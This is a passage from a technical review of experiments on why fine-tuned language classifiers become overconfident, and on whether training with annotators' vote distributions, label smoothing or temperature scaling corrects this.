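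Chen and colleagues conclude that a model becomes more confident as it fits its training data more closely. Later experiments support this for long training on small datasets, but they also show that the choice of examples affects confidence and that a model can become overconfident while fitting its training data less closely. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continued fine-tuning for performance eventually takes models already tuned to human preferences past the point where developers can restore calibration without losing performance.

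### Small training sets

Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) found in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* that fine-tuning with LoRA doesn't prevent overfitting. Developers often use LoRA to adapt large models, and it should limit overfitting because it freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The researchers used it on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, with 32 to 2,464 labelled examples from five tasks, such as sorting news articles and banking queries. They judged the models' probabilities by cross-entropy on new texts.

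Training until the training loss stopped falling generally gave the lowest error rates, but shorter training gave better probabilities. To choose the number of steps for the shorter run, Estienne and colleagues held out 30% of the examples and found when the loss on them was lowest. They then retrained on all the examples for that many steps. The two final models learned from the same data and differed only in training time, so the comparison is good evidence that long training itself makes the probabilities worse.

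They also found that a temperature fitted to held-out examples improved the probabilities, but one fitted to the fine-tuning examples changed nothing, because the model was already calibrated on those. The model was overconfident only on new texts, as it would be if it had partly memorised its training labels. This also fits Kohli's result that a model saved at its lowest validation loss needed almost no temperature correction for majority labels.

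A small training set doesn't always make calibration worse. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Flan-T5, a model already trained to follow instructions, on 50 examples for most tasks and 800 for political manifestos. The table gives ECE before and after fine-tuning, along with macro F1, a measure of classification quality that weights every category equally.

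| Task | ECE before | ECE after | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five grades | 0.14 | 0.40 | 42 | 46 |
| Hate speech, three classes | 0.32 | 0.35 | 37 | 58 |
| Political manifestos, eight topics | 0.43 | 0.20 | 15 | 36 |

These ECE figures may be unreliable. Li and colleagues report an ECE of 0.94 with an accuracy of 95.6% on a two-way sentiment task, which their formula cannot produce. With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5, so ECE at that accuracy could be at most about 0.52. If they miscalculated this figure, the others may be wrong too.

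Other measures do support the rise in overconfidence on five-grade film reviews. Li and colleagues compared a model that saw a few solved examples in its prompt with one fine-tuned on prompts of that kind. Fine-tuning cut the entropy of the predictions by two-thirds and raised the average log loss from 1.23 to 2.34. Giving all five grades equal probability would produce a log loss of 1.61, so the fine-tuned model's probabilities were worse than a uniform guess.

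More training examples lowered ECE on the film reviews. Fine-tuning improved the calibration of a larger version of Flan-T5 on every task where Li and colleagues tried it, but they tuned it with LoRA, so size was not the only difference.

### Examples the model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested whether the type of training example affects calibration. They sorted science questions by whether Llama 3 could already answer them before fine-tuning, then built six equal-sized training sets ranging from only unknown questions to only known ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the share of known questions, on the same dataset and on others. Three other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters showed the same trend.

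Accuracy on known questions levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas on unknown questions both rose together. The late rise in confidence that Chen and colleagues observed may therefore come largely from examples from which the model has little left to learn, but on which higher confidence still lowers the hard-label loss.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. They applied label smoothing only to known examples, meaning those the model had mastered, and updated the selection as training went on. ECE fell from 11.2% to 2.5%, with accuracy almost unchanged. Deleting known examples was less reliable, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

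These questions have a single correct answer, and the study has no data on annotator disagreement. Not knowing a fact is also different from finding a sentence ambiguous. But the result raises a question about disputed items: if easy examples raise confidence, do hard ones limit it?

### Limiting the pull of hard examples

Gollapudi and colleagues studied this in zeroth-order fine-tuning, a method that saves memory. Ordinary fine-tuning uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change with each weight. Zeroth-order fine-tuning instead nudges all the weights in a random direction, measures the loss, nudges them the opposite way and measures it again. It then moves the weights in whichever direction gave the lower loss, by an amount that depends on the difference. For training example $i$, the measured slope is

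$$a_i = \frac{f_i(w+\lambda u) - f_i(w-\lambda u)}{2\lambda}$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on that example, $w$ the weights, $u$ the random direction and $\lambda$ the size of the nudge. Each training step averages the slopes over a batch of 64 examples.

Per-sample clipping limits each example's slope to $c$ before averaging. With a limit of 50, a slope of 600 becomes 50 and a slope of 20 stays the same. The steepest slopes tend to come from examples whose training label the model gives a low probability, so clipping mostly reduces the influence of those examples.

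Gollapudi and colleagues prove that, averaged over random directions, clipping multiplies an example's gradient by

$$2\Phi(c/g) - 1$$

where $g$ is the length of the gradient and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $c = 50$, a gradient of length 5 keeps practically all its force. One of length 50 keeps 68%, for a pull of 34, and one of length 500 keeps 8%, for a pull of 40. A gradient ten times as long therefore pulls only 17% harder.

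RoBERTa was fine-tuned on SNLI with at most 512 examples per label. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.021 without clipping, 0.107 with a clipping limit of 50, and 0.137 with a limit of 10. Accuracy averaged 80.9% without clipping and 82.6% to 83.0% with limits between 5 and 100. The clipped models placed most of their predictions in the highest confidence bin.

Their explanation is that confident errors normally have a strong influence on training, which teaches the model to be cautious. Clipping reduces that influence, so confidence on easy examples can keep rising. The clipped models also had a higher training loss than the unclipped one (about 0.70 with a clipping limit of 10, compared with 0.45 without clipping). They became overconfident without fitting their labels more closely, which the account by Chen and colleagues would not predict.

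The learning rate was also higher with clipping (10 times higher with a limit of 50, and 50 times higher with a limit of 10), because training without clipping becomes unstable at such rates. The clipped models' weights ended up much further from their starting values. Gollapudi and colleagues show that these models reached a different solution, rather than the same one sooner, but they did not separate the effects of clipping and learning rate on calibration.

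It is also unclear whether the result applies to ordinary fine-tuning. With backpropagation, per-sample clipping raised the best accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.2%, and the study reports no calibration results for that setting. In zeroth-order training, clipping also improved the accuracy of OPT, a generative model, but all the ECE figures come from RoBERTa.

### Removing mislabelled and hard examples

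A further experiment removed examples instead of weakening them. Gollapudi and colleagues took 1,536 SNLI training examples, gave about 10% of them wrong labels on purpose, and trained a model with clipping. They then divided the examples into three groups:

- Flipped examples, about 10%, were those with the deliberately wrong labels.
- Hard examples, about 15%, had their original labels but exceeded the clipping limit more than 375 times. Each example came up about 417 times in training, so these exceeded it on roughly nine appearances in ten.
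- Easy examples, about 75%, were all the rest.

They trained new models on four combinations of these groups. Every training set included the easy examples, so the experiment does not show what happens without them.

| Training examples | Accuracy without clipping | Accuracy with clipping | ECE without clipping | ECE with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, hard and flipped | 77.6% | 79.4% | 0.070 | 0.114 |
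| Easy and flipped | 78.3% | 79.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Easy and hard | 80.4% | 81.3% | 0.032 | 0.120 |
| Easy only | 81.5% | 81.1% | 0.057 | 0.149 |

The contradictory labels on the flipped examples had made the unclipped model underconfident. Removing those examples raised its accuracy and more than halved its ECE. Also removing the hard examples raised accuracy by another 1.1 points but made the model overconfident. The share of predictions with confidence above 0.93 rose from about 23% to more than 53%.

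Cleaning a dataset can therefore raise both accuracy and overconfidence. Looking at ECE alone could hide the overconfidence. Training the unclipped model on only the easy examples instead of the full training set lowered its ECE from 0.070 to 0.057, but also changed it from underconfident to overconfident.

A mismatch between training and test data could produce this effect, because a classifier trained without disputed items will still encounter them later. Suppose 15% of test items are hard, and a model is right on 50% of those and on 90% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 84%. If it learned only from easy examples and reports 0.90 confidence on every item, it is overconfident by 6 points on average and by 40 points on the hard items.

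One weakness of the experiment is that removing the hard examples also made the training set about 17% smaller. The number of training steps stayed the same, so each remaining example came up about 20% more often, and more repetition can itself raise confidence. The study did not test for this by removing the same number of random examples.

The accuracy gain is also small. In five runs on the original SNLI examples, accuracy without clipping had a standard error of 0.37 points, which implies that two single runs would typically differ by about a point. The results of the removal experiment don't include a measure of variation between runs. In a separate test, dropping the 10% of examples with the highest loss improved accuracy on both SNLI and the sentiment dataset SST-2, which gives the accuracy result some support.

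Gollapudi and colleagues call the hard group ambiguous, but they identified it from clipping counts, without annotators' votes. Some of these examples are mislabelled. In one, the premise describes an excavator digging a hole, the hypothesis is that a child was there, and the SNLI label is entailment. This example exceeded the clipping limit 389 times. A more plausibly ambiguous example, in which "brightly lit" could describe either the buildings or the people in front of them, exceeded it 386 times, so the counts barely distinguish the two.

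Automatic cleaning methods have the same problem. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tests one that flags an example when a model trained on other data predicts a different label. A mismatch could mean that the label is wrong or that the annotator chose a reasonable minority reading. Removing flagged examples led to better classification than removing the same number at random, by up to 0.135 in macro F1 on one dataset. But the comparison didn't measure calibration, so it can't show whether filtering made the models more overconfident.

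Gollapudi and colleagues compute ECE against ordinary SNLI labels, so their figures do not measure overconfidence relative to the annotator distribution. A more direct experiment would take training items with many votes each, then fine-tune one model after removing the low-agreement items and another after removing items at random. Testing both models on ChaosNLI would show whether removing low-agreement items moves confidence further from the annotators' vote shares.

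### Shortcut learning

A model can also become confident because it relies on a few words that usually go with a label. Bihani and Rayz, in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for such shortcuts in five fine-tuned models on eight tasks, including hate speech and irony. For each prediction, they found the three words or word fragments that contributed most. They counted the prediction as relying on a shortcut if any of the three was among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset.

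More than half of the predictions met this definition for every model and task. On news topics, 92% to 97% did, but ECE was only 0.01 because the words usually indicated the correct topic. On hate speech, the share was similar, but ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. A model can thus look well calibrated if its shortcuts work on the test set.

Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their results support this only weakly. BERT had the most shortcut predictions of any model on both grammatical acceptability and question classification, but it had the lowest ECE on the first task and the highest on the second. Their main evidence is a score that divides F1 by the share of shortcut predictions, and a model can get a low score by classifying badly. On irony, BERT had one of the lowest scores despite having the fewest shortcut predictions.

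The definition also counts legitimate clues, such as "awesome" in a positive review. The study did not change the shortcuts available in training, so it cannot show that they cause overconfidence. Shortcuts remain a plausible explanation for overconfidence on some disputed posts. For example, a classifier may treat a slur as near-proof of hate, while annotators disagree about how the writer used it.

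*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) maps how a fine-tuned model's internal representations group texts, and compares texts that annotators agreed on with texts they disagreed on. Fine-tuning made the groups more uniform in their predicted labels. Texts with disagreement remained more scattered, but they also often fell into groups where the model predicted the same label for every text. This suggests that fine-tuning can make a model's predictions consistent even where annotators disagree. However, uniform labels do not measure confidence, because the model could have given its chosen label a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

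## Experiments on training with annotator distributions

The experiments on training time, clipping and data cleaning used one label per example. Replacing that label with the annotators' votes isolates the effect of the training target, because the texts and the model can stay the same. Extra votes are expensive, though, while developers can soften labels for free with label smoothing. Much of the research therefore tests whether real votes have any benefit that smoothing lacks.

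### How soft labels and label smoothing work

To train with soft labels, a developer collects several votes on each training text and divides the count for each label by the total. Votes of 62, 25 and 13 become the target (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). The developer then trains the model as usual, computing the cross-entropy loss against that target. Some researchers minimise KL divergence instead, which is equivalent. For validation, the developer keeps the version of the model whose predictions are closest to the vote shares on held-out texts. After training, the model needs no votes to classify a new text.

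Label smoothing needs only the majority label $y$. With $K$ labels and a smoothing strength $\alpha$, the target for label $k$ is

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the majority label and 0 for the others. With three labels and a strength of 0.3, the target for the 62/25/13 item is (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). An item on which all 100 annotators chose entailment gets exactly the same target.

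Smoothing also gives every minority label the same probability, which is often unrealistic. In inference data, annotators tend to split between neutral and one of the other labels, and seldom between entailment and contradiction. In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) averaged the smaller of each item's entailment and contradiction probabilities over ChaosNLI. The average was 0.03 for the human votes, 0.02 for a model trained on single labels and 0.06 after smoothing.

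### Hard, smoothed and soft targets on ChaosNLI

Kohli ran the most direct comparison. All the models started from the same version of DeBERTa, which its developers had already fine-tuned on ordinary inference data with hard labels. Kohli then trained each one on 2,179 ChaosNLI items, using hard labels, soft labels from all 100 votes, or label smoothing at one of five strengths, and tested it on 467 other items. The figures are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

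| Training target | Accuracy | Majority-label ECE | Soft Brier | KL | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.769 | 0.036 | 0.118 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, 0.05 | 0.765 | 0.047 | 0.109 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.049 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, 0.2 | 0.764 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, 0.3 | 0.774 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
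| Smoothing, 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft labels | 0.778 | 0.098 | 0.079 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Training on soft labels matched the annotators best on all three distribution measures, and its small gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Majority-label ECE ranked the models almost in reverse, so a developer who chose by ECE would pick the model whose confidence fits the annotators worst. ECE was nearly three times as high with soft labels as with hard labels, as expected from the oracle argument.

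At its best strength, smoothing achieved 57% of the KL reduction that soft labels did. But no strength raised the entropy correlation meaningfully above the hard-label figure, and heavy smoothing lowered it. The correlation is positive even with hard labels because the model is less confident when the majority label is hard to predict, and annotators often disagree on those items. Smoothing leaves the ranking of items by confidence roughly unchanged.

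The advantage of soft labels in entropy correlation was greater with a larger model, RoBERTa-large, which scored 0.353 with hard labels, 0.351 to 0.366 with smoothing and 0.615 with soft labels. Soft labels also led in a version of DeBERTa without the earlier inference training, which scored 0.280 with hard labels, 0.283 to 0.322 with smoothing and 0.497 with soft labels. In all nine runs, across three different training and test splits, soft labels beat the best smoothing strength on KL, soft Brier score and entropy correlation.

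Soft labels cut the soft Brier score by 0.039 compared with hard labels. In Kohli's breakdown, 0.028 of this came from reliability, which concerns average confidence within each bin, and smoothing at 0.3 achieved 0.021 of that 0.028. The other 0.011 came from resolution, which smoothing barely changed. Most of the improvement in squared error therefore came from lowering confidence in general. Soft labels also taught the model something about individual items, but the variation in how people vote on items in the same bin fell only from 0.087 to 0.076, so about seven-eighths of it remained.

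### Clear items and disputed items

Kohli also divided the test items into thirds by annotation entropy. The table gives the KL divergence from the votes in each third.

| Training target | Lowest entropy | Middle | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft labels | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

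Smoothing at 0.3 did better than hard labels on the disputed items but worse on the clearest ones. Suppose a model has learned the smoothed target perfectly and always predicts 0.80 for the majority label and 0.10 for each of the others. Its KL is 0.105 on the 62/25/13 item and 0.223 on a unanimous one. Raising the strength to 0.5 changes the prediction to (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), which lowers KL to 0.024 on the disputed item but raises it to 0.405 on the unanimous one. No single strength suits both items, and the smoothed targets contain no information that would help the model distinguish them.

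On the most disputed third, heavy smoothing scored better than soft labels, 0.143 against 0.167. The difference is within the variation between training runs, but it makes sense because votes on those items are closer to uniform. A study that tested only on such items could conclude that annotators' votes are not worth paying for. On the clearest third, heavy smoothing was worse by 0.144, so it would score better on a mixture of the two groups only if the most disputed items outnumbered the clearest by more than six to one. Annotators agree far more on ordinary inference data than on ChaosNLI, so heavy smoothing is an even worse choice for ordinary data.

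### The case that smoothing is enough

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*. They argued that a calibrated model already captures human disagreement, so developers could use label smoothing or temperature scaling instead of paying for extra votes. They first trained BERT on SNLI and MNLI, then trained it further on about 36,000 items with five votes each, using hard, smoothed or soft labels. The table shows the average distance from the ChaosNLI vote distributions, where 0 means identical.

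| Further training | Items from SNLI | Items from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | 0.343 |
| Hard labels | 0.261 | 0.348 |
| Smoothing, 0.80 on the majority label | 0.233 | 0.264 |
| Smoothing, 0.60 on the majority label | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| Soft labels from five votes | 0.192 | 0.276 |

Soft labels performed clearly better than smoothing on the SNLI items, while smoothing performed better by a smaller margin on the MNLI items. Smoothing also benefited from being tuned to each test set. Wang and colleagues chose its strength so that the target probability was a little above the model's accuracy on that set, which a developer with new, unlabelled text wouldn't know. On the SNLI items, the strength that worked best for MNLI gave worse results than no further training.

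The choice of training items probably explains why soft labels fell behind on MNLI. Wang and colleagues left out every item in ChaosNLI to keep training and test data separate, which removed many of the most disputed items. The soft-label model therefore learned mainly from items on which people agreed, and its confidence on the MNLI test items averaged 0.79, while its accuracy was 0.58. Smoothing at 0.60 lowered average confidence to 0.57 by imposing uncertainty on every item. Kohli's soft-label model trained on the same mix of items as it was tested on, with 100 votes per item instead of five.

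In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained only on SNLI items where the original model's confidence was at most 0.9 and used the rest for validation. On these validation items, soft labels moved predictions further from the five annotators' votes. This doesn't establish that soft labels harm confident predictions, because a model that sees no easy items in training may well be too cautious about them later. Gollapudi and colleagues found the opposite effect when they removed hard examples from training, which made a model overconfident.

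The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Wang and colleagues measured the average distance from the votes, and Kohli also found that smoothing achieves more than half of the available gain on a measure of that kind. Wang and colleagues did not calculate entropy correlation, on which smoothing failed. Their claim that a calibrated model must have captured disagreement is too strong, since a model can have the right average confidence without distinguishing clear items from disputed ones. Zhang and colleagues saw this in the spread of entropies across items. Smoothing brought average entropy close to the human average but left their model confident on no item.

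### How many votes are needed

Most projects cannot collect a hundred votes per item. To find out how many are enough, Kohli drew random samples of 3 to 100 votes for each training item and trained a model on each set of soft labels. Each figure is an average over five model seeds with five random samples each. The last two columns show the share of the improvement from hard labels to 100-vote soft labels that was achieved with each number of votes.

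| Votes per training item | KL | Entropy correlation | Share of KL gain | Share of correlation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.569 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.588 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.633 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.648 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.652 | 100% | 100% |

KL levels off at around 10 votes, while entropy correlation keeps improving until between 20 and 50. Kohli's explanation is that KL depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy depends more on the smaller shares. For example, a label that 13% of people would choose gets no votes in about two-thirds of three-vote samples.

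The hard label for each item in this comparison was the most common of its 100 votes, so training on the distribution of just three votes produced better probabilities than training on the majority label from all 100. The three-vote models also identified disputed items surprisingly well. The entropy of three votes has a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes on the same item, but a model trained on three votes per item reached a correlation of 0.569 on items it had never seen. This is possible because errors in individual targets partly cancel when a model learns from thousands of them.

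Many datasets already have three to five votes per item and publish them with a majority label, so soft labels require no additional annotation. A team that has to buy votes should probably first decide how it will use the probabilities. If it wants realistic confidence figures, ten votes per item may be enough. If the model has to choose which texts to send to human reviewers, ranking texts correctly by uncertainty matters more, and votes beyond ten continue to help.

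Adding a fraction of a vote to every label before calculating the shares can also improve small samples without collecting more votes. With a third of a vote added to each label, ten votes of 7, 3 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03 instead of 0.70, 0.30 and 0. In one set of Kohli's runs, this reduced KL with ten votes from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the same as with 100 votes (0.136). Entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, compared with 0.640 for 100 votes, but the rise was not statistically significant. With samples of three votes, adding a whole vote to each label made both measures worse.

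These thresholds are probably somewhat optimistic. Kohli reduced the votes only on training items, and used all 100 votes on the validation items to decide which version of each model to keep. A project with ten votes per item would have to make that choice with noisier data.

### More items or more votes per item

The curve also keeps the number of items fixed, so ten votes per item cost ten times as much as one. With a fixed budget, a developer who buys more votes per item can label fewer items. Zhang and colleagues tested this tradeoff by removing 10,000 single-label examples from RoBERTa's training data and adding 1,000 ChaosNLI items with ten votes each. They trained the model on the single labels first and then on the votes, and tested it on 500 other ChaosNLI items from each source.

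KL fell from 0.548 to 0.203 on SNLI items and from 0.799 to 0.179 on MNLI items. Training with smoothed labels lowered it only to 0.338 and 0.372. Accuracy against the 100-vote majority also rose, from 71% to 74% on SNLI and from 60% to 69% on MNLI. With a total budget of only 15,000 labels, using fewer examples with more labels each still improved KL but lowered accuracy against the original SNLI labels from 66.8% to 62.4%, perhaps because the model saw too few different examples.

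The experiment can't show that the extra votes caused all of the gain, because the added items came from ChaosNLI, like the test items, while the removed ones came from ordinary training data. Even with one label each, 1,000 items that resemble the test set might have helped. When Zhang and colleagues kept the total number of votes fixed and spread them as 5, 10 or 20 per item, they saw no change in the results. That comparison doesn't have the same flaw, and it suggests that how a fixed number of votes is divided matters little once each item has several.

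### Annotators and data outside the main test

A model trained and tested on the same annotators' votes could be learning their particular habits. To check, Kohli trained on 80 of the votes for each item and tested against the other 20. Entropy correlation was 0.577 with soft labels, 0.425 with hard labels and at most 0.417 with smoothing, which was tested at only two strengths. All the figures are lower than in the main comparison, as expected with only 20 reference votes per item, but the gap between soft labels and the other two methods remains.

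The "held-out annotators" check is narrower than its name suggests, because ChaosNLI publishes only the total votes for each label and nobody can tell which annotator cast which vote. Someone whose vote is among the 20 for one item may have voted in the 80 for another. The result shows that the model learned more than the chance errors in one set of votes, but not how well it would match people from a different country or with different training.

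Kohli repeated the annotation curve on the DICES set of 990 chatbot conversations, with the ratings reduced to safe or unsafe. KL was 0.323 with hard labels, 0.082 with three votes and 0.054 with 58 votes, while entropy correlation rose from 0.440 to 0.645 and then 0.771. Three votes therefore gave 90% of the gain in KL but 62% of the gain in correlation, much as on ChaosNLI. Kohli calls this result exploratory because the two datasets differ in many ways, including the number and balance of labels. Kohli also did not run smoothing on DICES. Any method that lowers confidence could produce some of the large drop in KL, though the rise in correlation is harder to explain that way.

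Singh and colleagues compared soft and hard labels on ChaosNLI, on texts rated for politeness with an average of 6.7 votes each, and on 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to cover the whole range of disagreement. They trained only a small two-layer classifier and did not fine-tune a language model. The classifier's input was an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that an existing network produced for each text or image.

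| | KL, hard labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Rise in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 119% |
| Politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 24% |
| Photographs | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 40% |

The average reduction in KL is about 20%, not the 32% that Singh and colleagues report. The reductions were 32% for the photographs, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness. The entropy correlation rose by 119%, but only from 0.130 to 0.284, well below what Kohli's hard-label model achieved. A fixed embedding probably loses much of the detail about how two sentences relate.

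Because the network was frozen, both classifiers received identical embeddings. Soft labels therefore can't have helped by changing how the network represents a text, only by changing what the classifier learned from the embeddings. But the study can't show how soft labels affect the much larger changes that happen when every layer is trained. Singh and colleagues also tuned each classifier separately, so the two used different learning rates and training lengths.

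### Fourteen ways of using the votes

Soft labels are one of many ways to train on disagreement. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets, including ChaosNLI, three sets of hateful or offensive posts, and descriptions of legal problems labelled by lawyers. The study used models with about 100 million parameters and, for the English datasets, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each combination of dataset, model and measure counted as one comparison with majority-vote training, for a total of 78.

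Two of the simplest methods, soft labels and repeated labelling, did best. Repeated labelling turns each vote into a separate training example, so the same text might appear three times as "hateful" and twice as "offensive". Each method beat majority-vote training in 68 of the 78 comparisons. More than half of the exceptions were on accuracy or F1 against the majority label, which naturally favour majority-vote training.

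More elaborate methods mostly did worse. These included weighting examples by how often their annotators agreed with the majority and training a separate output for each annotator. The separate outputs also failed to improve accuracy on HateXplain's disputed posts. Even methods that trained directly on one of the evaluation measures rarely beat soft labels on that measure. One of the worst methods computed the loss for every vote and trained only on the smallest. The model therefore learned only from the vote to which it already gave the highest probability, so it isn't surprising that it did worse than majority voting on ChaosNLI.

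With Llama 3, repeated labelling did better than soft labels on ChaosNLI and on one hate-speech dataset, even though the two methods have the same loss when averaged over all the votes. Kurniawan and colleagues ruled out longer training as the reason, because training with soft labels for as many steps did not improve the results. They suggest that a large model benefits from seeing one vote at a time, but they did not test this. Repeated labelling also takes much more compute, since 100 votes per item make the training set 100 times larger.

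These results show that training on annotators' votes helps in general, but they are only indirect evidence about overconfidence. None of the six measures separates predictions that are too confident from predictions that are wrong in some other way. One of them, soft accuracy, equals one minus DistCE when each text has a single label. None of the 14 methods was label smoothing, which doesn't need annotators' votes, so the study can't show how much of the gain a developer could have had without them.

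Kurniawan and colleagues also concluded that entropy correlation, the measure on which soft labels have their clearest advantage, is a poor one. They showed 18 lawyers pairs of predictions for the same legal problem, asked which was more accurate, and ranked the training methods by the answers. With RoBERTa, a method's entropy correlation was only weakly related to its score from the lawyers (0.34, not statistically significant), while a soft version of F1 reached 0.80.

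That conclusion goes too far. The lawyers judged one text at a time, but entropy correlation measures whether a model is less certain on some texts than on others, which nobody can see from a single text. With Llama 3, none of the measures had a statistically significant relationship with the lawyers' preferences. The experiment does support the narrower point that developers should not rely on entropy correlation alone.

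### Soft labels from a model instead of people

If another model could supply the label distributions, researchers would not need to collect votes from annotators. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) tested this in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, using images of digits. Some were handwritten, and others were made by a neural network that blended two digits into an ambiguous one. The blended images came with label distributions produced by a classifier. The researchers collected about six human judgements for each image, with each person answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

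The most common human answer differed from the original label on about a third of the blended images. In any study of soft labels, new votes can correct wrong labels as well as record disagreement. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues also trained models on the majority label from the new votes. The table shows the results for LeNet, a small image classifier, on blended images, judged against the human answers.

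| Training target | Accuracy, people agreed | Accuracy, people disagreed | KL, people agreed | KL, people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-generated labels | 77.7% | 56.3% | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| New human majority labels | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| Human soft labels | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.262 | 0.479 |

On images where annotators agreed, most of the gain in accuracy came from correcting the labels. Where they disagreed, correction and soft labels contributed about equally to accuracy, but soft labels also cut KL divergence by nearly half compared with the corrected majority labels. If the only comparison had been between model-generated labels and human soft labels, all of these improvements would have seemed to come from soft labels. Kohli's comparison doesn't have this problem because its hard and soft labels came from the same votes.

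Human soft labels also lowered confidence where it was too high. Late in training, LeNet's average probability for the target digit on disputed blended images was 0.82 with model-generated labels, 0.73 with human majority labels and 0.61 with human soft labels. For a slightly different network, the correlation between confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.10 with model-generated labels, −0.38 with human majority labels and −0.72 with human soft labels. The model-generated labels assigned uncertainty to different images than the annotators did, rather than being just a noisier version of human uncertainty.

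The results provide little evidence about model-generated labels for text because they come from small networks, simple images and one way of generating labels. A modern language model might predict people's disagreements much better. The results do show that softness alone doesn't make a distribution useful. Six votes per image were enough for a clear gain, although Pavlovic and colleagues did not measure the effect of more votes.

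### Should a model copy annotators' mistakes?

Soft labels treat every vote as information about the right answer. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of it. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, also argues against treating variation as noise, since tasks can be subjective and texts can have several plausible answers. Both arguments depend on the disagreement being genuine, because a model trained to match votes that differ by mistake learns the mistakes too.

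How much annotator mistakes harm a model trained on their votes depends on the kind of mistake. If everyone would choose entailment after reading carefully, but one vote in ten is a random click, the average target is 0.93 for entailment and 0.03 for each of the other two labels. Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 produces the same target. The model ends up about 7 points less confident than it should be on clear items, which is a mild error. Mistakes that many annotators share are worse. If a third of them misread the same double negative, the model learns to give the wrong label a third of the probability on sentences of that type, and collecting more votes only makes it learn this more precisely.

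The Dawid–Skene model is a statistical model of annotators that assumes every item has one true label and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong. Kohli applied it to the two DICES datasets, and it gave one label a probability above 0.99 for 92% of the conversations in one dataset and 98% in the other. It reached this near-certainty by estimating that annotators recognise a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, which is little better than chance. Training on its output would be almost the same as training on the hard labels that soft labels were meant to replace.

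With ten votes per conversation on the smaller dataset, the KL divergence from the full set of votes was 4.29 for the Dawid–Skene labels and 0.32 for the raw shares. Kohli acknowledges that this comparison can't show which is right, because it uses raw votes as the reference. Dawid–Skene assumes that disagreement is error, the opposite of what soft labels assume. Its near-certain labels would be the better target if the annotators who called a conversation safe had missed something dangerous in it.

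Removing careless annotators before calculating the shares is a more modest remedy, but *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that spam filtering distorts label distributions. A filter that removes people who often disagree with the majority will also remove careful people with unusual views. Checks with known answers, like those used for ChaosNLI, are safer because they test attention on items that aren't in dispute. They still miss errors that careful people share, which can only be found by examining the reasons behind the votes.

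## Experiments on corrections made after training

A team that can't retrain a classifier can still adjust its output probabilities, withhold some answers, or return several plausible labels instead of one. These methods differ widely in how many annotations they need and how many inputs they leave unanswered.

### How to fit a correction

Tao and colleagues tested several calibrators, most of them variants of temperature scaling. The developer runs the finished model on a set of calibration items, saves the logits, and searches for the temperature $T$ that minimises

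$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k t_{ik}\log \text{softmax}(z_i/T)_k$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of logits for item $i$, and $t_{ik}$ is the target probability for label $k$. The variants differ only in the target:

- Ordinary temperature scaling puts the whole target on the majority label.
- Temperature scaling on annotator distributions uses the vote shares.
- The one-annotation version draws a single vote at random for each item and puts the whole target on that label. For the running example, that label is entailment in 62% of draws.
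- The majority-only version smooths the majority labels. The developer first works out how much probability the uncorrected model gives, on average, to labels other than the majority one, and uses that figure as the smoothing strength.

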